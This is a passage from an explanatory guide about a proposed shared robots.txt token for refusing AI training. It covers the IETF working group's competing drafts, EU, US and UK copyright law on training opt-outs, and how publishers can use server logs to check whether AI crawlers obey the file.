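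Kelley's draft expires on 3 May 2027. Every Internet-Draft expires after six months, but an author can renew it for another six by submitting a new version. Microsoft plans to start honouring the token three months before the expiry date, and its announcement doesn't make the start depend on the draft's status. If Kelley let the draft lapse, the companies could keep reading the token, but site owners would be relying on an expired document for its rules.

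### AIPREF's first two years

The IETF approved AIPREF's charter on 7 January 2025, according to the group history on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. AIPREF had until the end of August 2025 to send the steering group two documents, one defining a vocabulary of uses, such as training and search, and the other explaining how to attach preferences about those uses to content. In September 2025, with neither document ready, the IETF official who oversees AIPREF moved both deadlines to August 2026.

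The IETF charter limits AIPREF to expressing preferences. It excludes technical enforcement, authenticating crawlers and auditing AI training. Even a finished standard would therefore give a newspaper no new way to make a company comply.

Most of the delay has come from arguments about what companies do with content after training. At a meeting in Madrid in July 2025, members spent most of their time on a proposed category called "ai-use", according to Open Future (2026), a European think tank. Critics on the mailing list called the category too broad and wanted the first version of the vocabulary to cover only training. The chairs answered that the charter also covers the use of AI models. Kelley's token covers only training, which is roughly what those critics asked for.

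The chairs' slides for the group's November 2025 meeting in Montreal, published by the IETF, show how fragile the agreement was. The group had seemed to converge after an earlier meeting in Brussels, but a last call failed. Shortly before Montreal, the editors proposed a revised vocabulary that let publishers use the "search" preference to refuse summaries of their work. According to the IETF blog post about the proposal, it had no consensus and left known problems unsolved.

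By March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, complained that members made progress at working meetings but little between meetings, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026).

Version 08 of the vocabulary, which Keller and Thomson submitted on 14 September 2026, has three categories: AI training, AI use and search. AI use means giving content to a generative model when the user has not provided that content directly. Members still disagree about what "directly" means. If a resident pastes the newspaper's article about the swimming pool into a chatbot, she has clearly provided it. If she pastes only the link and the chatbot fetches the article, the draft leaves open whether she has. This matters a lot to publishers, because a company could describe much of its fetching as something a user asked for.

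The August 2026 deadline passed as well, and version 08 came out two weeks later, still without the group's consensus.

### Content-Usage and why the group set it aside

AIPREF already had a way of refusing training in robots.txt before Kelley wrote his draft. Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, proposed a new kind of line called Content-Usage. Gary Illyes works at Google, and Martin Thomson, who also co-edits the vocabulary, works at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. With their proposal, the newspaper could write:

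```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /admin/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press-kit/ train-ai=y
```

The third line opts the whole site out of training, and the fourth allows it on the press kit. A server can also send the same preference in an HTTP header with each file, which would suit photographs and PDFs that people share by direct link.

One line can carry several preferences. If the newspaper wanted search engines to list its articles but refused both training and grounding, it could use all three labels from version 08:

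```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

Content-Usage differs from Kelley's token in three ways that affect how an owner would write the file.

A Content-Usage line applies only to the group that contains it. If GPTBot has its own group, it ignores a refusal under "User-Agent: *", so the newspaper would have to repeat the line in every group. With the token, it could refuse in a single group.

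Content-Usage also can't express a preference about pages that a crawler may not fetch. If the newspaper blocks all crawlers from its archive, then under Illyes and Thomson's rules it has expressed no preference about training on the archive, even if a company later gets a copy from a supplier. A refusal under the token still covers that copy.

When two Content-Usage lines for the same path conflict, the stricter one applies, whereas conflicting rules for the token allow training. The editors who wrote contradictory rules for the events listings used the token, so they allowed training that they would have refused with Content-Usage.

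Kelley told the mailing list that the group had set the attachment draft aside to make progress on the vocabulary, Search Engine Journal reports. Working on the vocabulary first makes sense, because "train-ai=n" has no meaning until the group has defined "train-ai". The chairs had already put attachment last on the agenda for the Montreal meeting, "time permitting". But the group has not abandoned the draft, and Search Engine Journal was still covering it as an active proposal on 22 October 2026, eight days before the companies' announcements.

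### What the group has done with Kelley's draft

Members began to discuss Kelley's draft within days. The IETF's mailing list archive (2026) lists replies from Laurent Le Meur on 2 November, Nate Hake on 3 November, Cooper on 4 November and Nottingham on 5 November. JF Farny asked the group to clarify how "no preference" differs from "allowed", and whom a reading of robots.txt binds and for how long. A company that trains on a two-year-old copy of an article, for example, needs to know whether to follow the robots.txt from that time or the current one.

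By 6 November nobody had called for the group to adopt the draft. That day Nottingham circulated an agenda for the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco and a poll about a possible meeting in February 2027. Given the group's pace so far, a published standard is unlikely before Microsoft and Google start to honour the token.

According to Cooper, the group may adopt the draft, merge its contents into the attachment draft or do neither. A merger seems most natural, since both documents explain how to attach the same preferences to the same file. An owner might then be able to use either the token or a Content-Usage line, and the group would have to specify which applies when the two conflict.

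### Four ways to write "no training"

Two other proposals came from companies that wanted a signal sooner or wanted it to cover more.

Cloudflare already offers its version, Content Signals, to customers, who can publish a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" in robots.txt. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) sets out the categories in an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which expired in April 2026. The "ai-train" category covers training or fine-tuning any AI model, so it is broader than Kelley's token, which applies only to models that generate content.

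Microsoft's earlier proposal would have added a line called DisallowAITraining. In April 2025, Canel and Madhavan replaced that name with a placeholder in *Robots Exclusion Protocol Extension* so that the working group's vocabulary could supply the term. They also wanted site owners to be able to state the same preference in an HTTP header or a meta tag. Madhavan later wrote the October 2026 post in which Microsoft adopted Kelley's token for robots.txt instead.

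| Signal | How to refuse training on a whole site | What else it can express | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley's token | `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` followed by `Disallow: /` | Permission to train, for the whole site or by path | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have promised to |
| Content-Usage | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` | Preferences on AI use and search | The four companies' promise does not cover it, and Google's parser skips the line |
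| Content Signals | `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` | Preferences on grounding and search | Cloudflare publishes it for customers, but the four companies' promise does not cover it |
| DisallowAITraining | `DisallowAITraining: /` | Preferences on other uses, in the 2025 version | No company has promised to, and the draft expired in October 2025 |

The signal that lets publishers specify the least has the most support, probably because an AI company can more easily promise not to train on a page than promise to keep its chatbot from using the page at all.

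Cloudflare uses other companies' controls as well as its own signal. Since 15 September 2026, its "Disallow AI Training" setting has used Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, according to the Polish report *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI*. The IETF never standardised either control, but they work because Google and Apple have each said what theirs means.

### A standard in practice

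Cooper argues that the token may not need the IETF. Once the four largest search and AI providers support it, it could become the usual way to refuse training "regardless of where the standards end up", if enough sites add it to their files.

The history of robots.txt supports this argument. Site owners and crawler operators used the file for 28 years before the IETF published a specification for it. They did so because the large search engines read it, and a new search engine had good reason to read a file that most sites already had. The token could spread in the same way. If millions of sites carry it, a developer outside the four will find it harder to justify not checking for it.

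Microsoft's NoArchive and NoCache tags, however, show that a signal without a standard behind it lasts only as long as companies choose to honour it. No standards body had agreed the meaning Microsoft gave the tags for AI, and the company is now withdrawing that meaning with four months' notice. The token is safer because four competitors have promised to honour it, and if one stopped, the others would see. But nothing obliges them to keep the same rules for exceptions or to give notice of a change.

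The token's meaning could also change even if its spelling doesn't, because Kelley takes his definition of training from a vocabulary that the group is still editing. Version 08 excludes models that companies use for scoring. If the group keeps that wording, the newspaper will have a weaker case that training a preference model on its articles counts as AI training.

### The missing search preference

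Cooper mainly criticizes Kelley for offering no equivalent token for search. Google and Microsoft, which handle almost all web searches, have both signed up and could have given sites a simple way to declare, in her words, "search: yes; AI training: no". The group had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search, so Kelley could have borrowed it as he did the definition of training.

Such a token is useful to the newspaper because the vocabulary's definition of search excludes summaries. A publisher that allowed search and refused AI use could therefore ask every search engine to list its articles but not write answers from them. The newspaper doesn't need the token to keep its place in search results, because refusing training doesn't affect that.

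A publisher can already ask for this at both companies, but it has to change a setting in Search Console for Google and add a tag to every page for Microsoft. The shared token removes this kind of duplication for training, but not for inference, the stage at which a finished model produces answers. Publishers now care more about inference, and Cooper notes that the industry's attention has moved there from training.

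Kelley's design leaves room for more tokens, since the abstract of his draft describes a "per-purpose policy token" and gives training only as an example. Adding one for search would be technically easy, but the companies would have to agree to honour it, and they could lose more from a site that refused summaries than from one that refused training. Until they agree, a site owner gains nothing by inventing a similar name for search, because no company will look for it.

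### Imposing a draft, or ending a delay

Alex Springer is technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on AI standards. He told Digiday that the companies had decided to "unilaterally wield their collective weight" to impose a new standard. He called support for "an unreviewed draft" the antithesis of the IETF's purpose, which is to let people reach agreement in public. He also said the token falls far short of what content owners require, partly because it treats silence as permission.

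The dates support what Springer says about the process. The first reply to Kelley's draft on the mailing list came three days after the announcements, so the other members of the group could not comment on the text before the companies committed to it. OpenAI said its promise "strengthens our continued participation" in the IETF discussions, but Cooper describes the company's contributions to AIPREF as minimal.

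Google defends the draft by saying that it drew on outside feedback. In the post that Schwartz quotes, Mueller adds that Google will keep working to refine and standardise the draft through the IETF. But private feedback is a poor substitute for open review, because other publishers can't see or answer it.

The companies have a better argument about the definition of training, which Google considers ready to use. Cooper's account largely supports this. She reports that members have made progress towards settling the definition, though some wording is still under discussion, while the talks on AI use remain contentious. If the definition had to wait for agreement on AI use, a publisher that only wants to refuse training would have to wait for a dispute about grounding to end, and the group has already missed two deadlines.

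The other argument is that many crawlers already in operation can parse the token but not a Content-Usage line. Cooper considers this the main advantage of Kelley's approach. It does save work, but only a modest amount, because each company still has to write software that looks for the token and keeps refused pages out of its training data. Google needs until 2027 to do this, even with a format chosen for its convenience.

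Springer is right that the companies bypassed the group, but waiting for it would have left publishers with nothing new this year, as the companies say. The group can still influence the next version. If members ask for changes, such as a token for search or a different rule for ties, the companies' response will show whether they consider the draft open to change.

A publisher that agrees with Springer may not want to add the token, because each site that does strengthens the case for treating it as the standard. But without the token, the publisher's site would depend on company-specific groups, and there will be none for Microsoft. The publisher can add the token and still send its objections to AIPREF's mailing list, which anyone may join.

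### Which signals to publish now

The shared group and the company-specific groups are enough for the newspaper, and a Content-Usage line would add little today. The newspaper could still include one to state its wishes on grounding. This would do no harm at Google, which skips the line. The labels are case-sensitive, so "Train-AI=n" would express no preference, and they could change before the vocabulary is final.

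If the newspaper uses Cloudflare, its robots.txt may already contain Content Signals that nobody on the staff wrote. The newspaper can keep them, but they should agree with the shared group. For example, Cloudflare might publish "ai-train=no" for the whole site while the newspaper allows training on its press kit under the token. A company that reads both signals and follows Keller and Thomson's rule for conflicts would apply the stricter one and leave the press kit out of its training data.

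DisallowAITraining is not worth adding. Any copies of it in an old file can go, as long as the shared group is there.

The newspaper should check the status page for Kelley's draft in early February, when Microsoft starts, and again after 3 May. A new version number means the rules may have changed, and a new name beginning with "draft-ietf-aipref" means the group has adopted the draft. If the group chooses a different spelling, the newspaper should add the new one beside the old and keep both until all four companies confirm that they read the new one.

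## What legal weight the refusal carries

A company that promises to honour the newspaper's refusal and then ignores it may not be breaking the law. The promise itself gives site owners little they could enforce in any country. The legal effect of a refusal varies by country, as does the law on pages whose owners have said nothing.

| Where a company copies the page | The owner has refused training | The owner has said nothing |
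|---|---|---|
| European Union | A company needs permission, if the refusal is in a suitable form | A company may probably train on pages it can lawfully access |
| United States | The answer depends on fair use, whatever the owner has said | The answer depends on fair use |
| United Kingdom | A company needs permission for commercial training | A company needs permission for commercial training |

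### Whether the promise binds the companies

None of the four companies signed a contract with site owners. OpenAI calls its promise a "voluntary effort" and adds that it "will continue to adapt its practices" as the standards discussions evolve. Google's post, which Schwartz quotes, also describes intentions, using the phrases "plans to" and "aim to support". If OpenAI dropped the signal in 2028, a newspaper would have no contract to enforce.

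The US Federal Trade Commission has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception, and might take the same view of a broken promise about training. A site owner could also claim to have relied on the promise, for example by deleting the GPTBot group in its robots.txt file. Nobody has tested either argument on this promise, and Google's wording, "aim to support", would be hard to enforce. Microsoft's promise is firmer because it names a day.

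Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and PCMag, has already accused OpenAI in court of breaking an assurance about robots.txt. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to block GPTBot in the file, then reconfigured the crawler to bypass it. Judge Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, assumed the allegations were true but still refused to let Ziff Davis add them to its case (*In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). Ziff Davis was trying to prove that OpenAI had circumvented an access control, so a claim based on the assurance itself might go differently.

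### The right to reserve in the European Union

A company has to copy works to train a model, and copying normally requires the copyright holder's permission. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4, anyone with lawful access to works may copy them for this purpose. Lawful access includes access to pages freely available online, according to Mondaq's *Text And Data Mining For AI Training*, which describes Finland's version of the rule.

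Under Article 4(3), the exception applies only if the copyright holder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For online content, the Directive gives machine-readable means as an example. Once the newspaper has reserved the use this way, a company can't rely on Article 4 to train on its articles. The reservation doesn't affect a narrower exception for scientific research.

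The shared token looks like a reservation of this kind, but it covers only the training of generative models, which is narrower than text and data mining under Article 4(3). A newspaper that wants to reserve all text and data mining has to say so separately, for example in its terms of use.

In addition, the right to reserve belongs to the copyright holder, who may not be the person editing robots.txt. Keller and Thomson point out that a preference in that file implies only that it came from the server. If a freelance photographer owns the pictures of the swimming pool, the newspaper should get her agreement before refusing on her behalf.

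The Court of Justice of the European Union may yet change how these rules apply to AI. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked it, in *Like Company v. Google*, whether training a chatbot's model counts as reproduction and, if so, whether the mining exception covers it. If the exception doesn't cover training, companies will need permission even from owners who haven't reserved their rights. If training isn't reproduction, owners will have nothing to reserve under Article 4(3). In a July 2026 response to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) was still leaving the meaning of the reservation to the court.

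### What counts as machine-readable

The leading ruling comes from Hamburg, where a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a large dataset of links to images. According to the law firm Garrigues, the city's higher regional court held that a reservation is "machine-readable" only if software can find it, interpret it and apply it automatically and reliably. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

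Under that test, a sentence in a website's terms is a risky way to refuse, although Mondaq's account of Finnish law lists website terms among the acceptable methods. The token should be safer, because the four companies will struggle to argue that software can't find and apply it once they have written software that does. Until then, they can still make that argument.

The shared group is better evidence of a general reservation than a group for GPTBot, because it is addressed to everyone who trains generative models. Another developer can point out that a GPTBot group is addressed only to OpenAI. A developer outside the four could still argue that it had no duty to look for a name from one person's draft.

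The term "machine readability" is unsettled enough that Thom Vaughan of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of the web, has written an Internet-Draft just to define it. In *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, Vaughan (2026) notes that people widely use the term when discussing content use.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act creates a duty to respect reservations, which a regulator can enforce. Article 53 requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a copyright policy, and in particular to identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3). The provision, quoted in Agenda Digitale's *Un registro europeo delle opere per proteggerle dall'intelligenza artificiale*, mentions using "state-of-the-art technologies" to do this.

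The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with Article 53 and show that they do by other means.

Signatories of the Code promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for AI companies and publishers. Mueller called the shared token "consistent with" the Code, which is weaker than saying the Code requires Google to honour it. The Code plainly covers a robots.txt group for GPTBot, which is an instruction to a crawler. Because the shared token isn't an instruction to a crawler, a signatory could ignore it and still argue that its crawlers had respected robots.txt.

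The Code's signatories have also promised to follow other appropriate machine-readable protocols, including those that international or European standards bodies have adopted. Publishers would therefore gain if the IETF approved Kelley's draft, because signatories would find it much harder to drop the token.

A protocol could also gain recognition through a list that the Commission set out to make. The Commission consulted on candidates from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 and planned workshops at which companies and copyright holders would agree on protocols. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, it would then publish the list and review it at least every two years. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes several competing protocols, including TDMRep, which its designers built specifically for Article 4(3). Kelley submitted his draft nine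 months after the consultation closed, so nobody could have proposed the draft's token during the consultation.

The Commission is also considering bigger changes. Its second consultation, which closed on 3 November 2026, covered a central register of opt-outs, a duty on companies to disclose their crawlers, and a presumption that a company has used a work unless it proves otherwise. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) stresses that the Commission has not said which it prefers. The presumption would help publishers most, because they can't inspect a training collection to prove that it contains their articles.

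The Commission's AI Office enforces Article 53. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining model providers on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The newspaper can't collect any of the fines. It can complain to the company, because signatories agreed to name a contact and handle complaints from copyright holders, and it can send its evidence to the AI Office. To get damages, it would have to sue for copyright infringement in a national court.

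### Fair use in the United States

American law has no counterpart to Article 4(3). A company that copies without permission can defend itself by showing fair use. Courts judge fair use case by case, and the four main factors they weigh do not include whether the owner objected. Those factors are the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much of it the company copied; and the effect on the market for the work.

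On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit issued the first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database, and trained it on questions drawn from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The court rejected the fair use defence because ROSS was using the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw and could have trained on the court opinions themselves, which are free.

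Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that the court counted harm to the market for licensing works as training data. That reasoning favors publishers, because a company can damage this market just by training without paying. But the tool in the case only retrieved existing passages, and the judges expressly distinguished it from generative AI. The ruling also binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which doesn't include New York or California.

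Two California judges found in 2025 that training large language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the finding covered books Anthropic had acquired lawfully, but not the library it had built from pirated copies. The case later settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence he had, but warned that a better-prepared plaintiff might win by showing that AI output was flooding the market for the originals.

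The most important case for news publishers is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the claims of The New York Times, Ziff Davis and others against OpenAI. In September both sides asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. He had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders by 6 November but had not ruled by 11 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Boston 25 News) reports that the Justice Department has told him the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm".

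The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that the foundation thought training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. If Judge Stein agreed, American publishers' strongest legal claim would be against fetching and reproducing their pages, which the shared opt-out doesn't cover.

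The companies' promise therefore matters most to American publishers if courts rule that training is fair use, because publishers that refuse would then have only OpenAI's voluntary restraint to rely on. If training isn't fair use, OpenAI will need permission from publishers whether or not they have refused.

### Whether ignoring robots.txt breaks the ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that its robots.txt files were such a measure and that OpenAI had circumvented them.

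Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025 for two reasons. First, robots.txt does not control access, just as a "keep off the grass" sign does not, because a crawler can fetch the page without a password, a key or any other step. Second, disregarding a request is not circumvention, which requires something more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer. Three days later he rejected Ziff Davis's attempt to repair the claim. Ziff Davis had argued that reputable crawlers obey the file by default, but the file was still a request.

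Publishers who hoped to use Section 1201 would do better with a real barrier. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a California court let a claim proceed over YouTube's "rolling cipher", which scrambles the addresses of video files to prevent downloading, even though anyone could watch the videos. McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, criticises the decision for treating ordinary web design as a legally protected lock. But a barrier does not guarantee success. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's Section 1201 suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, though Google may refile.

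The Ziff Davis ruling is narrow, and the publisher's claims that OpenAI infringed its copyright by training on its articles are still pending. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* adds that Stein did not decide whether ignoring the file could be trespass or break computer access laws, though a scraper would surely cite his ruling. Those arguments apply only if a crawler went where the owner had told it not to go, so they depend on the groups for named crawlers, not on the shared token.

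### What a published refusal can prove

A refusal may still help a publisher in an American court, mainly as evidence against implied permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), an author sued Google for showing searchers stored copies of his pages. The court held that he had given Google an implied licence, because he knew a "noarchive" tag would prevent this and had not used it. A company could try the same argument about training against a site with no shared group, but not easily against one that had refused.

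If a court finds that training infringed copyright, a refusal could also help show that the company acted wilfully. A finding of wilfulness raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work, if the publisher registered the work in time. OpenAI would answer that it honestly believed its training was fair use, and the Justice Department's support makes that argument somewhat more persuasive.

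Reddit's suit against Anthropic shows how important notice can be. According to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), a judge let most of the case go ahead in 2026, including a claim that Anthropic interfered with Reddit's contracts by continuing to scrape after Reddit had told it to stop. The ruling does not decide whether Anthropic is liable. Reddit also relied on its user agreement and had complained to the company directly, while the newspaper would have only a line in a file. The newspaper can strengthen its position by forbidding AI training in its terms of use and writing to any company it catches ignoring the refusal.

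### The United Kingdom

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. A company that copies the newspaper's articles in Britain to train a commercial model therefore needs permission, even if the newspaper has never mentioned AI. The token doesn't create or extend the newspaper's right to refuse.

Developers can make a refusal harder to enforce in Britain by training their models abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, but during the 2025 trial it dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The High Court then rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, and Getty got permission to appeal on that point.

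In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception similar to the EU's, which would let companies train on any work whose owner had not reserved the rights. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. If Parliament adopts the proposal, British owners who say nothing will lose a right they now have. Owners may be able to keep it by adding a group to robots.txt. Google's duties under the competition regulator's June code of conduct don't depend on the token.

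### Whether the opt-out turns silence into consent

Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR objects to more than how the companies introduced the token. He believes AI companies should need an owner's direct permission to use content. He told Digiday that a widely adopted opt-out would normalise what he sees as the companies' view, that "content is fair game for AI training" unless the owner objects.

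His account of the companies is accurate. OpenAI argues in court that it needs no permission, and Microsoft allows training by default. But the documents behind the token don't adopt that position. Under Kelley's draft, a site without the group has expressed no preference, which is different from "Allow". Keller and Thomson write that their vocabulary "takes no position on what default might be assigned" when a preference is unknown, and that stating one is "without prejudice to applicable laws". Thomson wrote in an earlier draft, *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), that such signals were not meant to replace copyright licensing. A company that trains on a site with no stated preference can't cite any of these texts as permission.

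That neutrality protects the companies as well. Keller and Thomson's draft expressly preserves exceptions to copyright and leaves each recipient to choose whether to follow a preference. A company could receive the newspaper's refusal, train anyway and claim fair use without contradicting the draft.

Springer believes that use requires permission, which is already the law for commercial training in Britain. The EU instead chose an opt-out for text and data mining in 2019, so his objection there is to the Directive more than to the token. Other publishers share his view. GreatReporter's *European Publishers Call Out Meta for Revised Wording* (2026) reports that the European Publishers Council, which is fighting Meta's new terms for business accounts, wants "separate, express authorisation" for extra uses of its members' work. The Council says that preferences about crawling can't replace enforceable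 limits on what a company collects and reuses.

*Field v. Google* is a good reason to take seriously the prediction that the token will normalise training without consent. The court inferred permission partly because refusing was easy and the author knew how to do it. The shared opt-out makes refusing AI training easier and better known than ever. A judge who wanted to infer consent from silence would have stronger grounds in 2028 than in 2023, whatever disclaimers the drafts contain.

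The reply that a preference signal takes no position on the law is therefore correct about the text but understates the signal's effects. Still, the token adds only a little to the existing default, which GPTBot and Google-Extended have followed since 2023. A publisher that leaves out the group in protest becomes one more site that states no preference. The newspaper can refuse under the token and also state in its terms of use that it permits AI training only by written agreement, and that the absence of a signal on any page or copy is not permission. That wouldn't bind a court, but it would make consent much harder to infer.

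## How to check whether the companies obey

A site owner can use the server's log to check whether a crawler stays off the pages that robots.txt disallows, because the log records every visit. The owner can't use it to check whether a company trains on the pages its crawler fetches. When Googlebot fetches the newspaper's article about the swimming pool, the log records the time, the page, the visitor's IP address and the name the visitor gave. The entry is the same whether Google uses its copy for search results, grounding, training or all three.

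Crawlers that serve several uses made more than a third of classified crawler requests in data that *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI agents for access to websites, cites. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that even if a company uses a separate crawler for search, a site owner can't verify its claim that it doesn't train on the pages that crawler collected.

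The newspaper can therefore use its own logs to test only one part of its refusal, the groups for named crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot. The checks below work for crawlers that identify themselves, but they won't detect undeclared scrapers or copies that a company buys.

### Check the file that crawlers receive

The live robots.txt may differ from the one the newspaper wrote. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs from AI training, depending on the country. Content delivery networks such as Cloudflare, which pass traffic between a site and its visitors, can also change the file. The newspaper should check the live file again after any change of host or publishing software.

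The newspaper can next check whether software finds the shared group. With the complete file shown earlier, the newspaper can run a robots.txt tester twice on /news/pool-to-close, once with the shared token as the crawler's name and once with an invented name. The result should be "blocked" for the token and "allowed" for the invented name. If both results are "blocked", the tester may be reading the general group.

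This test catches most misspellings, but a company's parser may still give a different result from the tester. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in about 1% of the sites they studied. They also found that a parser used in earlier research had misread the grouping rules and so missed many refusals.

A crawler may also get a different response from the one the owner sees in a browser. If the newspaper's firewall blocks GPTBot from every address on the site, it may return a 403 ("forbidden") error for robots.txt. RFC 9309 lets a crawler treat that error as if the site had no robots.txt. The firewall still keeps GPTBot out, but GPTBot can't read the refusal under the shared token, which also covers copies that OpenAI gets elsewhere. The newspaper can fix this by exempting robots.txt from the firewall rule, then checking the log for a successful request (status 200).

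### Check that the visitor is genuine

Anyone can write a program that calls itself GPTBot. To check whether a visitor is genuine, a site owner can compare its IP address with the list that the crawler's operator publishes. For Googlebot and Bingbot, the owner can also look up the address's hostname, confirm that it belongs to Google or Microsoft, and check that it resolves to the same address. A newer method, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures.

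When Liu and colleagues did their study, OpenAI published the IP addresses of its crawlers, but Anthropic did not publish ClaudeBot's. A site owner should check whether Anthropic has since published a list before accusing it.

If the visitor's address matches one on the list of the company's addresses, the request came from the company, and a visit to a blocked page is evidence against it. If it doesn't match, the visitor is probably an impostor, though the list may be out of date. Sites behind a CDN need to log the visitor's original address, because the server may otherwise record only the CDN's.

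Neither Google-Extended nor the shared token will ever appear in the log as a visitor.

### Record when each crawler reads robots.txt

The log also contains requests for robots.txt itself. For each crawler, the newspaper should record the time, the subdomain and the status of the response. The times matter because a crawler may rely on a saved copy for the 24 hours that RFC 9309 allows. Suppose the newspaper blocks GPTBot from the whole site at 09:00 on Monday:

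| Time | GPTBot's request | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:30 | /robots.txt | GPTBot has the old rules |
| Monday, 15:00 | /news/pool-to-close | No breach, because GPTBot may still use its saved copy |
| Tuesday, 08:10 | /robots.txt | GPTBot has received the block |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | /news/pool-to-close | GPTBot has fetched a page that it knew was blocked |

OpenAI couldn't blame the last request on a machine that still had Monday's copy, because that copy expired at 08:30 on Tuesday.

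When a publisher uses the shared token to refuse AI training, a successful request for robots.txt shows only that the company received the refusal. The request could have come from any of the company's crawlers, since they all download the same file.

A crawler may have read robots.txt even if the newspaper's server log shows no request for it, because a CDN can answer from a stored copy without contacting the server. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) turned off caching on their test site behind Cloudflare so that every request would appear in their log. The newspaper could turn off caching for robots.txt alone, or use the CDN's own logs.

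### Keep dated copies

A company may train on a page a year or more after collecting it, but many web hosts delete their logs after a few weeks. The newspaper should save the live robots.txt every day and keep its record of AI crawlers' visits for as long as it might want to complain.

It should also save the file in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine now and then, because a copy held by someone else is harder to dispute. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues, 2025) used the archive's snapshots to trace how popular sites changed their rules for AI crawlers between January 2023 and April 2025.

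Dated copies of the opt-out request show what the newspaper asked for on a given day, and the logs show which companies retrieved it. Neither can show what a company did with the article afterwards.

### What the ScalePost figure shows

ScalePost, a company that measures visibility in AI services, monitored more than 50 publisher properties for crawlers from the four companies that made the promise. It told Digiday that the crawlers had made about 1 billion requests in 30 days and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. Digiday took this as a sign that crawlers rarely check the file, but the figure is easy to misread.

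The arithmetic suggests otherwise:

- 0.15% of 1 billion is 1.5 million requests for robots.txt in 30 days.
- That is 50,000 a day across all the properties.
- Divided among 50 properties, it is 1,000 a day each. There were more than 50, so the true average is somewhat lower.

With the 24-hour allowance, 20 requests a day would be enough for a site with one hostname, even if the four companies had 20 crawlers between them. The average property received up to 50 times as many. Some of the excess is expected, because a large publisher may have dozens of subdomains, each with its own file, and a company may run one crawler on many machines that each read the file separately. But the total gives no reason to think the crawlers check too rarely.

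The percentage is low because these crawlers fetch so many pages. If a crawler reads robots.txt once a day and fetches 100 pages a day, about 1% of its requests are for that file. At 100,000 pages a day, the share falls to 0.001%, even though its copy of the rules is just as up to date.

ScalePost's figure of 1.5 million requests doesn't show that the crawlers obey, either, because a crawler can read the file and then ignore it. Googlebot might also account for almost all of the requests and another crawler for none, and the requests could be concentrated on a few properties.

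A more useful breakdown would give, for each crawler and hostname, the share of page requests made within 24 hours of a successful request for robots.txt. It would also count visits to blocked pages after the crawler had received the rule blocking them. ScalePost would need to confirm that the visitors were genuine and separate crawlers that collect pages in bulk from those that open a page because a user asked a question. Even that breakdown would measure only obedience to crawl rules and would not show whether the companies had used the pages for training.

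### How the crawlers behaved in tests

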